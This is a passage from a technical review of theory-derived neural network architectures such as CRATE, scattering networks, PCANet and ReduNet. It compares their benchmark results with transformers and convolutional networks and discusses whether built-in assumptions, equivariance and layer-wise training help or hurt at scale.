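R is the coding rate, and the first two terms expand and compress as in ReduNet. In the third, ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries in Z. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* adds this term because coding rates stay the same when everything rotates together, so they can't determine which axes to use. The sparsity term favours axes along which each token has only a few nonzero entries.

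### Attention as a compression step

Each layer takes one step to reduce Rᶜ and then one step on the other two terms. With γ = p/(Nε²), the gradient of Rᶜ is

γ Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z (I + γM_k)⁻¹, where M_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ)

M_k is a table of how similar each pair of tokens is within subspace k. Inverting a matrix of this size is expensive, so Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with I − γM_k, just as 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. They then apply the softmax function to M_k, which turns each column into fractions that sum to one, so that a token draws mainly on others in its own subspace. For a step of size κ, the result is

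(1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z softmax(M_k)

The sum is an attention layer with K heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel. A standard head has three learned matrices. The query and key matrices produce the vectors whose similarity determines the fractions, and the value matrix produces the information to be mixed. In CRATE, the derivation uses U_k for all three jobs and again to turn each head's result back into a token.

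The working network keeps all of Z instead of the fraction 1 − κγ in this formula, which gives it the same skip connection as a standard transformer. It also replaces the formula's final U_k matrices with a freely learned output matrix.

### Sparse coding in place of the two-matrix block

The remaining step should make the tokens sparse without reducing R(Z). Following the gradient of R(Z) directly would again require a matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues instead introduce a dictionary D, a square matrix whose columns are nearly at right angles. Multiplying by D hardly changes the coding rate, so the step only needs to find a sparse Z′ for which DZ′ is close to Y, the output of the attention step.

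Zarka and colleagues had unrolled 12 steps of an algorithm for this kind of problem on top of scattering features. CRATE takes one:

Z′ = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle term corrects the reconstruction error, and subtracting ηλ pushes small values to zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the move from the objective to this sparse-coding problem has no rigorous justification.

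In a standard transformer, the corresponding block computes

Y + W₂σ(W₁ᵀY)

Here W₁ expands each token to four times its length, σ is a simple non-linear function, and W₂ shrinks the token back to its original length. Together, the two matrices contain eight times as many weights as D.

Backpropagation learns separate U_k, output and dictionary matrices for every layer.

### A plateau on ImageNet

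Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and two small vision transformers on ImageNet with the same recipe.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| Vision transformer, Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| Vision transformer, Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

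CRATE-Base came within 1.6 points of a vision transformer with about as many weights. But CRATE-Large, with more than three times as many weights as CRATE-Base, scored only half a point higher, slightly below even the smallest vision transformer.

This plateau may not be caused by CRATE's design. The models were trained only on ImageNet images, altered only by cropping and mirroring, and Yu and colleagues point out that enlarging a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone doesn't reliably help either.

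Changing CRATE-Base to follow the theory more closely made it less accurate. Restoring the derived output matrix lowered its accuracy from 70.8% to 63.3%. Separately, replacing the sparse-coding step with one from a more careful derivation lowered it from 70.8% to 68.6%.

### Three changes

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the sparse-coding block was too small. They trained CRATE-Base in a new setup, pretraining it on the larger ImageNet-21K collection and fine-tuning it on the usual ImageNet, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They then changed the block in three stages.

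| Network | Accuracy | Gain in points | Counterpart in a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CRATE | 68.5% | – | – |
| With four times as many dictionary patterns | 73.8% | 5.3 | W₁ expands each token fourfold |
| With a separate second dictionary | 75.8% | 2.0 | W₁ and W₂ are separate matrices |
| With a shortcut around the block | 76.5% | 0.7 | The block adds its result to its input |

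The first change made the dictionary overcomplete, meaning that it had more patterns than a token has numbers. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such dictionaries are comparatively easy to learn, and Yu and colleagues had expected them to help CRATE scale. But the change also added many weights, and together the three changes took the Base network from about 23 million weights to more than 72 million, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of an overcomplete dictionary from that of a bigger network.

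The new block finds a sparse code for each token in two steps:

A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ − ηDᵀ(DA₁ − Y) − ηλ)

The block's output is Y + D̂A₂, where D̂ is the second dictionary. If the block stopped after the first step, it would output Y + D̂ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ), which is the output of a standard transformer block with a fixed threshold. The second step is therefore the main remaining difference between this half of the layer and an ordinary transformer. It also adds computation. With 16-pixel patches, the Base version of CRATE-α uses 25.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.6 billion for the corresponding vision transformer.

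The second dictionary weakens the link to the theory. Multiplying the code by D approximately rebuilds the token, but the result of multiplying it by D̂ need not resemble the token at all. Zarka and colleagues had rejected a similar change to their scattering network for that reason, but Yang and colleagues kept the second dictionary, which made their network more accurate. They say the network remains mathematically interpretable because the block still finds sparse patterns in each token and uses them to refine it. However, the original objective included making the tokens themselves sparse. The codes inside the block are still sparse, but the tokens it passes on no longer have to be.

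### How close CRATE-α came to the vision transformer

Yang and colleagues compared plain CRATE's 70.8% accuracy with 84.0% for a vision transformer of the same depth and width. This exaggerates the difference between the architectures, because CRATE had trained on ImageNet alone. The 84.0% matches the result Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported for this network after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. Without the extra images, their network reached 77.9%, so nearly half of the 13-point gap came from the pretraining data.

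With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the Base version of CRATE-α reached 81.2% accuracy, cutting the gap to 2.8 points. For a closer comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the Large version bigger input images. It then used about 10% more computation than the vision transformer, ran at almost the same speed, and reached 84.6%, against the vision transformer's 85.2%.

The 85.1% result came from the Large version with patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Smaller patches preserve more detail but produce more tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 784 tokens with 8-pixel patches and 49 with 32-pixel patches. Training the network with 8-pixel patches took about 39,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips. Pretraining with 32-pixel patches and fine-tuning with 8-pixel ones took about 6,100 core-hours and gave 84.2%.

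Going from Base to Large added 1.9 points with 8-pixel patches and 3.7 points with 32-pixel patches. Yang and colleagues contrast this with plain CRATE's half-point gain, but that result came from ImageNet alone, so the comparison changes both the data and the architecture.

The largest version, with 527 million weights, learned to match photographs to captions using DataComp-1B, a very large collection of images and text from the web. It then classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet labels, 2.5 points more than the Large version. A standard vision transformer of the same size class did better, but the comparison was loose because that model trained with larger batches and more varied alterations of the images.

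### A step in the wrong direction

The scaling study kept CRATE's attention step unchanged. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) found that this step tends to increase Rᶜ, the coding rate it was derived to reduce.

The problem comes from keeping the whole of Z instead of the fraction 1 − κγ. The missing part, −κγZ, shrinks the tokens, and without it the step only adds to them. The simplest case is one token consisting of a single number z, with one subspace and γ = 1. Then Rᶜ is ½ log(1 + z²), and its gradient is

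z/(1 + z²) ≈ z − z³

Suppose z and the step size are both 0.5. The exact gradient moves z to 0.30 and the approximation moves it to 0.31, and both reduce Rᶜ from 0.11 to less than 0.05. If the first-order term z is dropped, only −z³ remains, and subtracting it raises z to 0.56 and Rᶜ to 0.14.

Even with both terms, the approximation moves z the wrong way when z is above 1, because z − z³ is then negative. Hu and colleagues saw both problems when they passed random tokens through 12 attention layers with no sparse-coding steps in between. Rᶜ fell with the exact gradient but rose with the two-term approximation and with CRATE's actual formula.

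A complete network behaves better. Before training, CRATE's full objective improved almost continuously through the first nine layers, then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparse-coding step provides some of the compression that attention fails to provide. But as training went on, the objective got worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information needed to tell the classes apart.

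Yu and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that trained layers compress and sparsify better than untrained ones. But they measured compression and sparsity separately on ImageNet, whereas Hu and colleagues combined both with R(Z) into a single score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Correcting the theory and departing from it

Hu and colleagues then compared several versions of the attention step in a small 12-layer network. The simplest correction subtracts the attention result instead of adding it, so that the step reduces Rᶜ. Their other versions keep the addition and change the output matrix.

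| Version | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal derivation | 3.94 million | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Fixed random output matrix | 3.94 million | 80.73% | – |
| Literal derivation with the sign corrected | 3.94 million | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| No output matrix | 3.94 million | 83.18% | – |
| Derived output matrix, transposed | 3.94 million | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Freely learned output matrix (CRATE) | 5.71 million | 86.67% | 62.40% |

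Correcting the sign added 4.65 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the objective has some value, since the network classified images better when it followed the objective more closely.

But departing from the derivation helped more. Transposing the output matrix (swapping its rows and columns) has no justification in the theory, yet it beat the corrected version by about four points on CIFAR-10 with the same number of weights. Even removing the matrix beat the corrected version. In the literal derivation, each head writes its result back into the subspace it read from. The versions that scored higher let it write elsewhere, which may make it easier for later layers to combine information from different heads, though the objective doesn't require this.

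These are small networks on small images, and Hu and colleagues did not try the corrected sign on ImageNet. Using the derived output matrix also hurts on ImageNet, where it lowered Yu and colleagues' score by 7.5 points.

### What the objective predicts

Although training makes the objective worse, the objective still helps predict which networks will do well on new images. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width, training settings and version of the attention step, until each had nearly fitted its training images. They then compared each network's score on the objective with its generalisation gap, the difference between its error on new images and on training images.

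For the narrower networks, the rank correlation between sparse rate reduction and the gap was 0.445, so if two networks are picked at random, the one with the better score has the smaller gap about 72% of the time. The best of the 22 other measures tested, which is based on how confidently a network separates the classes, reached 0.415. For the wider networks, sparse rate reduction reached 0.407 and the best alternative reached 0.337.

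Using the objective during training helped much less. Adding the last layer's score to the training error raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.74 points for the literal version and by 0.12 points for ordinary CRATE. When Hu and colleagues instead used the score of a randomly chosen layer each time, accuracy fell in all four versions they tried. They limit their conclusions to CRATE and its variants, because the formula has no clear meaning for a standard transformer with separate query, key and value matrices.

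### Attention-only and faster versions

CRATE-α enlarged the sparse-coding block, but later researchers tried to remove it. In 2025, Peng Wang and colleagues derived an attention-only transformer by treating each layer as a step that removes noise from the tokens. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of network differently, by moving the task of spreading out the tokens from the architecture to the training objective. For that objective it uses LeJEPA, a method of learning from unlabelled images. Unrolling an algorithm for the other two terms then gives layers with attention and a ReLU but no dictionary.

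Bai and colleagues' Base network had 14.4 million weights, a third fewer than CRATE. With the same training, it reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 89.18% for CRATE and 84.20% for the 2025 attention-only design. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.02 points behind CRATE. They also pretrained it on ImageNet without labels, but reported accuracy only after fine-tuning on the two CIFAR datasets, where it was about 0.8 points behind CRATE.

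They then replaced the two-matrix blocks in a standard vision transformer with a plain ReLU. With pretrained starting weights and guidance from a second network, the reduced version reached 93.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 7.2 million weights, while the original reached 93.58% with 21.4 million. The block seemed unnecessary here, but enlarging it gave CRATE-α most of its gain on ImageNet, so a result on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to which parts a larger network needs.

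The Token Statistics Transformer of 2024 changed the attention step instead. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the computation. Writing the coding-rate objective in a different form leads to an attention step whose computation only doubles, which matters most for long sequences. The model was tested on ImageNet and on long sequences.

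### Language models

Yang and colleagues also trained CRATE-α to predict the next token in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The loss on this task is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

| Model | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 60 million | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α-Small | 57 million | 3.28 |
| CRATE-α-Base | 120 million | 3.14 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.85 |

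A difference of 0.29 means that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, gave the correct token about a third more probability on average than CRATE-α-Base did. Yang and colleagues stopped training CRATE-α-Base after 55% of the planned steps and CRATE-α-Small after 80%, because they ran short of time and computing power. Further training would probably have narrowed the gap, but by how much is unclear. CRATE-α-Small beat plain CRATE with slightly fewer weights and less training, so the changes to the block do more than make the network bigger.

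The derivation above lets each token draw on all the others, but a model that predicts text may use only earlier tokens. The March 2026 edition of the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues adds a derivation of CRATE with this restriction.

*PRISM* (Huang, 2026) offers another derivation for text. It gives each layer two sets of subspaces, one for signal and one for noise, and subtracts the noise's attention output from the signal's. Since text has no obvious equivalent of noise, Huang reinterprets the signal as long-range meaning and the noise as local grammar and repetition. A version with 50 million weights had a lower loss on simple children's stories than a GPT-2 model with 22 million. With 124 million weights on OpenWebText, PRISM's loss was about 3.10, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2. Huang reused the settings from the children's stories and calls the findings preliminary.

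## Did the derived designs build in the wrong assumptions?

A built-in assumption lets a network learn from fewer examples, but if the assumption is only roughly true, it also causes errors that more data can't remove. That would explain why derived designs did well on small image collections and then fell behind. The explanation fits scattering networks well and PCANet partly. It fits ReduNet and CRATE less well, because they trailed even when data was scarce. Networks with built-in assumptions also don't always fall behind at scale. Where a symmetry holds exactly, as in physics, networks with it built in have kept their lead in some large experiments, though plain networks have caught up in others.

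### How an assumption can help and then hurt

A network with no assumptions must choose among nearly all possible functions from inputs to outputs. An assumption rules out most of them, so the network needs fewer examples to settle on one. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studied this effect in infinitely wide convolutional networks, which are easier to analyse mathematically. The number of examples needed to learn a function normally grows very rapidly with the size of the input, but these networks avoid that growth if the function is local, meaning that it depends on small neighbourhoods of the input.

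If the assumption is only roughly true, it rules out the correct function as well. Take two invented networks whose errors, in percentage points, depend on the number of training examples n:

with the assumption: 2 + 20,000/n

without it: 100,000/n

With 10,000 examples, the constrained network has an error of 4 points and the free one 10. With 40,000, both have an error of 2.5 points. With a million, the constrained network's error is still 2.02 points, while the free one's has fallen to 0.1.

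A false assumption can cause a permanent error like these 2 points. For example, a network that ignores rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9. A true but incomplete assumption can also cause one if the design fixes the rest of the network in advance, because training then can't supply what is missing. If the assumption is true and training can supply everything else, the 2 points disappear. The constrained network then always has a fifth of the free network's error, but the difference shrinks from 8 points at 10,000 examples to 0.08 at a million. By then the free network has learned nearly everything the assumption would have provided.

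A false assumption can hurt from the start. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points in a ring where two classes alternate like petals, so that turning the ring by 1/n of a circle changes nothing. One network averaged its output over n rotations by the correct angle, and another used 0.7 times that angle. The misaligned network needed more examples to reach 80% accuracy than a network with no constraint, and each doubling of n increased its relative disadvantage by about 70%. This exploratory experiment was in two dimensions, and its estimate of how much data the correct symmetry saves was very uncertain, but the harm from the wrong symmetry was much clearer.

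### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The vision transformer is the best-known example of a free design overtaking a constrained one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers and residual networks on random samples of 9, 30 and 90 million images from Google's collection of 303 million, using the same settings throughout. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's features using a few ImageNet photographs per class. A small transformer did much worse than a 50-layer residual network of similar speed after pretraining on 9 million images, but better after pretraining on 90 million. A larger transformer and residual network showed the same reversal.

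The transformer learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. Its design cut the image into patches but otherwise contained almost no information about how they were arranged. During training it learned a vector for each position, and neighbouring positions ended up with similar vectors. Some attention heads in the early layers also attended mostly to nearby patches, much as a convolution does.

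Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put convolutional layers in front of some transformers. A small hybrid reached 84.90% accuracy on ImageNet with 106 × 10¹⁸ operations of pretraining, while a pure transformer reached 84.15% with 224 × 10¹⁸. Among the largest models, a hybrid and a pure transformer both reached 87.12% with similar computation. The convolutional layers helped small models and made no difference to large ones, as one would expect if the assumption they build in is true but can be learned.

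Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that convolution holds large networks back. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes gradually modernising a convolutional network by borrowing design decisions from transformers but keeping the convolutions. The result competed well with transformers on accuracy and scalability. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that many papers had compared transformers with weak convolutional baselines, typically the original residual network. They pretrained NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. The table compares their largest network with transformers that other researchers had pretrained on about 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues estimated the computation for all four models on the same type of Google chip.

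| Network | Type | Pretraining, in core-hours | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The NFNets were optimised for this chip and are less efficient on others, so the comparison somewhat favours them. Even so, any permanent error caused by convolution is too small to see at this scale. The 2020 crossover therefore came at least partly from comparing a new transformer with an older convolutional design.

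Convolution may have survived because its assumption constrains the network only loosely. Each layer combines only neighbouring pixels, but a deep stack of layers can combine information from the whole image, and training sets all the weights. A scattering network uses fixed wavelets, which leave training much less room to compensate for a wrong assumption.

### Symmetries that hold exactly

Most assumptions about photographs are approximate, but the laws of physics don't depend on which way the axes point. If someone rotates a scene of colliding blocks, including the direction of gravity, the outcome rotates with it. Building in an exact symmetry like this should cause no permanent error, but it is unclear whether the saving still matters once data and computation are plentiful.

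Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at a third. Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that is exactly equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They varied the training computation C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and fitted a curve to the lowest error at each budget:

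standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer had roughly half the error of the standard one across the range. Extrapolating the two error curves makes them cross at about 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the curves would ever cross.

Brehmer and colleagues then kept the amount of computation fixed and reduced the number of different training examples. The standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant one, but it caught up when they used data augmentation, randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting each example each time they reused it. Catching up required thousands of passes through the data. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better.

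That lead is measured in operation counts, and models with equal counts could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The standard transformer also had built-in assumptions. Both networks ignored token order and moved each object as a rigid body, and the rigidity constraint substantially improved accuracy.

Google DeepMind dropped exact symmetry in AlphaFold 3, its system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules. In AlphaFold 2, the part that produced the final structure represented a protein through a local coordinate frame for each amino acid and a set of angles for its side chain. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, a network that predicts atom coordinates directly and has no built-in equivariance to rotations and shifts. Instead, the network was trained on randomly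 rotated and shifted structures.

Abramson and colleagues had found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. The frames and angles were also awkward for drugs, DNA and other molecules that aren't made of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 predicted protein structures more accurately than its predecessor, but so much else had changed that we can't tell how dropping equivariance affected accuracy. The network could probably learn rotational symmetry without having it built in, whereas the amino-acid frames suited proteins but hindered the model when the task widened to other molecules.

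### Does the lead grow or shrink for molecules?

The sharpest disagreement is about neural force fields, networks that replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the positions and types of its atoms. When the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. In all four, atoms repeatedly exchange information with nearby atoms. As compute C increased, the error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), and the exponent γ depended on the architecture.

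| Network | Geometric information it uses | γ | Error remaining after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Relative positions, with no symmetry constraint | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

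On these figures, the equivariant networks' lead grows with every increase in computation, and the ratio of the errors changes. A true assumption kept that ratio constant in the earlier example of two invented networks, and roughly constant for Brehmer and colleagues' transformers.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the symmetry to the plain network. When they trained it on 1% of the data repeated 100 times, using rotated copies prevented overfitting but left the exponent at about 0.14. Penalising the network for inconsistent predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule required about six times as much computation and didn't improve the exponent either.

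Symmetry may not explain the whole effect, because the networks differ in other ways. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, yet it scaled better than EGNN, perhaps because each of its messages takes four atoms into account. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the size of the effect surprising. Rotation involves only three degrees of freedom, while a molecule has three for every atom.

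Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, reached a more favourable conclusion about plain networks. They trained a standard language-model transformer with a billion weights on the raw atomic coordinates of 4 million molecules. Its accuracy was competitive with that of a 6-million-weight eSEN network trained with the same amount of computation, and it ran faster.

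The transformer also learned much of the physics that had not been built in. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost correctly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (0.99 corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees). In the early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. The attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of traditional networks usually cut off interactions by hand.

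The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one level of computation, so their result can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as computation increases. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh didn't use a transformer as their plain network because transformers had trained unstably in their tests, so they may have measured a weaker plain design. Comparing a well-trained transformer with eSEN over a wide range of compute budgets would be more informative than either result.

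Other researchers have looked for a compromise between enforcing rotational symmetry and ignoring it. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a generic transformer whose training objective encourages its internal vectors to respect rotational symmetry, and reports that this scales better than data augmentation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) identifies EScAIP, a network that doesn't strictly enforce the symmetry, as the leading force field of the time.

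Learned symmetry is least reliable for inputs unlike the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that increasing model size, adding data and improving training methods raised equivariance more than an architectural correction did. But the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew on unfamiliar kinds of image. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that a plain network trained on every orientation could match an equivariant one on the task, although its symmetry was never exact. If training covers only some orientations, a plain network's design does not constrain how it handles the others.

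### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made the general case against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* quotes its opening claim, that over 70 years of research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this view, hand-built knowledge helps at first, but a general method overtakes it once enough computation is available.

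Sutton's argument is about how much a design leaves to learning. It clearly applies to PCANet, whose filters stop changing much after a few thousand images. It applies less clearly to CRATE, which learns all its weights in training and can use more data when made larger. A design derived from theory can therefore still leave a great deal to learning.

Smith and colleagues say their results reinforce the lesson, since convolutional networks and transformers performed almost equally well with the same resources. But they limit the claim to "sensibly designed" models, which must be able to express complicated functions and reliably pass error signals through their layers. Several derived designs fail one of these conditions. The same evidence weakens the idea that fewer assumptions are always better, because convolutional networks make stronger assumptions about images than transformers do and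 still performed about as well.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) objects that the lesson depends on high-quality data. Computation can't replace missing labelled examples, and scattering still has an advantage when they are scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh go further, arguing that researchers should build symmetry into a network rather than leave the network to discover it, especially at large scale, because doing so changes how quickly the error falls. Their results support this for some force fields, but an exact law of physics is a much safer assumption than a theory of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

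### Which assumptions failed?

If a derived design fell behind because it gave up flexibility to learn from fewer examples, it should have done better than designs found by trial and error when examples were scarce. Checking whether it did gives a rough test of this explanation for each design.

| Design | Main assumption | Did it lead with little data? | Best description of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
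| Scattering | Shifts and small bends rarely change what an image shows | Yes | True but incomplete |
| PCANet | The directions in which patches vary most make useful features | On some faces and digits | Often false |
| Capsule networks | Each part belongs to one whole | Not clearly, against strong baselines | Not properly tested |
| ReduNet | Each class lies close to its own flat subspace | No | False for most photographs |
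| CRATE | Tokens lie near a few subspaces and have sparse descriptions | No | Partly true, but applied too strictly |

Scattering fits the pattern best, because the hybrid network did best when trained on small samples of CIFAR-10 but not on the full set. A trained network would have learned to do what the wavelets do anyway, and the theory didn't cover how to combine channels.

PCANet's assumption holds when the largest variations in a patch are also the informative ones, as with pen strokes against random noise. In photographs, a change in lighting can alter a patch more than a change of object. The filters never receive an error signal, so PCANet can't learn to ignore lighting.

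The evidence on capsule networks doesn't settle whether their assumption about parts and wholes is wrong, because the networks hardly formed the part-whole trees they were meant to build. But the narrower assumption that a network can account for everything in the picture looks false for ordinary photographs.

ReduNet assumes that image classes are flat subspaces. Real ones aren't, and nothing in its layer-by-layer construction corrects the mismatch. If the assumption were right, ReduNet should have had an advantage when data was limited, but with a few hundred handwritten digits it did worse than an ordinary convolutional network, although its task was somewhat harder.

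CRATE also trailed a vision transformer of similar size when both were trained only on ImageNet. Correcting the sign of its attention step helped, so its compression objective probably has some value. But accuracy rose further when attention heads no longer had to write back into the subspace they read from, so that derived rule seems too strict, even if the broader idea is sound. Poor training or too little tuning could also explain the gap, since either could leave a design behind at every dataset size.

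## Are derived designs harder to train, or badly served by hardware?

A design can suit the data and still perform worse than its rivals, because training never finds good weights for it or because it runs too slowly to test properly. Scattering networks and PCANet fell short mostly because their weights were not trained on the final task. Weak error signals and slow software both held back capsule networks, but neither explains why these networks often did as well or better with their routing removed. None of these problems affects CRATE much.

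### Training one layer at a time

PCANet and ReduNet calculate each layer once and never revise it, which might be enough to make any network perform badly, however good its theory. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon tested this idea on ordinary convolutional networks in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018). They trained one convolutional layer together with a temporary classifier that predicted the label from the layer's output. Then they froze the layer, discarded the classifier, and trained a second layer on top with a new classifier, and so on. The simplest temporary classifier was linear, and the others had one or two convolutional layers.

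| Network | Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, linear temporary classifiers | One layer at a time | 58.1% |
| Eight layers, classifiers with one extra layer | One layer at a time | 65.7% |
| Eight layers, classifiers with two extra layers | One layer at a time | 69.7% |
| VGG-11 | One layer at a time | 67.6% |
| VGG-11 | End to end | 67.9% |
| AlexNet | End to end | 56.5% |
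| 152-layer residual network | End to end | 78.3% |

The two versions of VGG-11 make the fairest comparison because they have the same layout, and the one trained one layer at a time scored only 0.3 points lower. Training layer by layer can also save memory. A five-layer network reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10 when trained this way and 89.7% when trained end to end, but end-to-end training needed five times as much graphics memory.

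When a temporary classifier has convolutional layers of its own, the error signal passes back through them, so the layer underneath learns features that a small network can use, not just a linear classifier. This partly prepares it for the layers added later. The last temporary classifier also stays in the finished network, which makes the 69.7% network deeper than the 58.1% one and probably accounts for some of the gain. Belilovsky and colleagues did not try the method on residual networks.

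They also measured how well a linear classifier could separate the CIFAR-10 classes after each layer. Networks trained with linear temporary classifiers separated the classes fastest in the early layers, but networks trained with deeper ones separated them better by the end. Pulling the classes as far apart as possible at every layer therefore seems to limit how well the later layers can separate them. ReduNet may have the same weakness, since each of its layers takes the step that raises rate reduction fastest from the current position.

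A poor error signal reduces accuracy much more than layer-by-layer training does, but the loss can look small in tests on small images. Feedback alignment, which sends the error backwards through fixed random weights, was 5 points less accurate than backpropagation on the small images of CIFAR-10 (62.6% against 67.6%) and 44 points less accurate on ImageNet (6.6% against 50.9%).

Later work on local learning suggests that PCANet was held back more by giving its filters no information about the task than by fixing them one layer at a time. In the 2026 tests by Hua and colleagues, Hebbian PCA, which uses no error signal, fell much further behind backpropagation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A similar rule that received a little information about the error made up most of the difference. Alotaibi and Wilson's deep descendant of PCANet, which gives every layer a target based on the labels, roughly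 matched small residual networks on small images.

### Gradient descent against guessing

Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Many different settings of the weights usually fit the same training data. If nearly all of these settings also worked on new data, the method used to find one would matter little.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. The task was to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, given that the table has a simple structure. For example, if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row is a multiple of it that starts with 2, the missing number must be 4. But a network trained only on the other three numbers can fit them perfectly and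 still predict any value for the fourth.

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights chosen without using the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can do well on this task. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves and approaches perfect results, although the proof covers only networks without non-linear functions. In the team's experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth. Two earlier groups had compared the methods on ordinary neural networks and reached conflicting conclusions.

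The theorems don't cover image classifiers, so we can't use them to work out how much ReduNet or PCANet lost by avoiding gradient descent. But they show that weights that fit the training data can be useless on other data, depending on the method used to find them. ReduNet's rotation-invariant network had a milder form of this problem, fitting its training digits perfectly but doing poorly on new ones.

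### Trainability as a selected trait

End-to-end training works only if gradient descent can find good weights, and some layouts make this much harder than others. In the classic example, a 56-layer plain network had higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. Kaiming He and colleagues fixed this by adding shortcut connections.

One benefit of the shortcut is easy to see in a layer with a single number going in and a single number coming out. In a plain layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the layer's slope, F′(x). With a shortcut, it multiplies the signal by

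1 + F′(x)

If every slope is 0.8, 56 plain layers shrink the signal to about four millionths of its original size. A block with a shortcut passes the signal on at full strength even if the block's own slope is zero. But this can't be the whole explanation. Kaiming He and colleagues, who kept the shortcut because it worked, found that the error signals in their plain networks were a healthy size, because other layers rescaled the numbers along the way.

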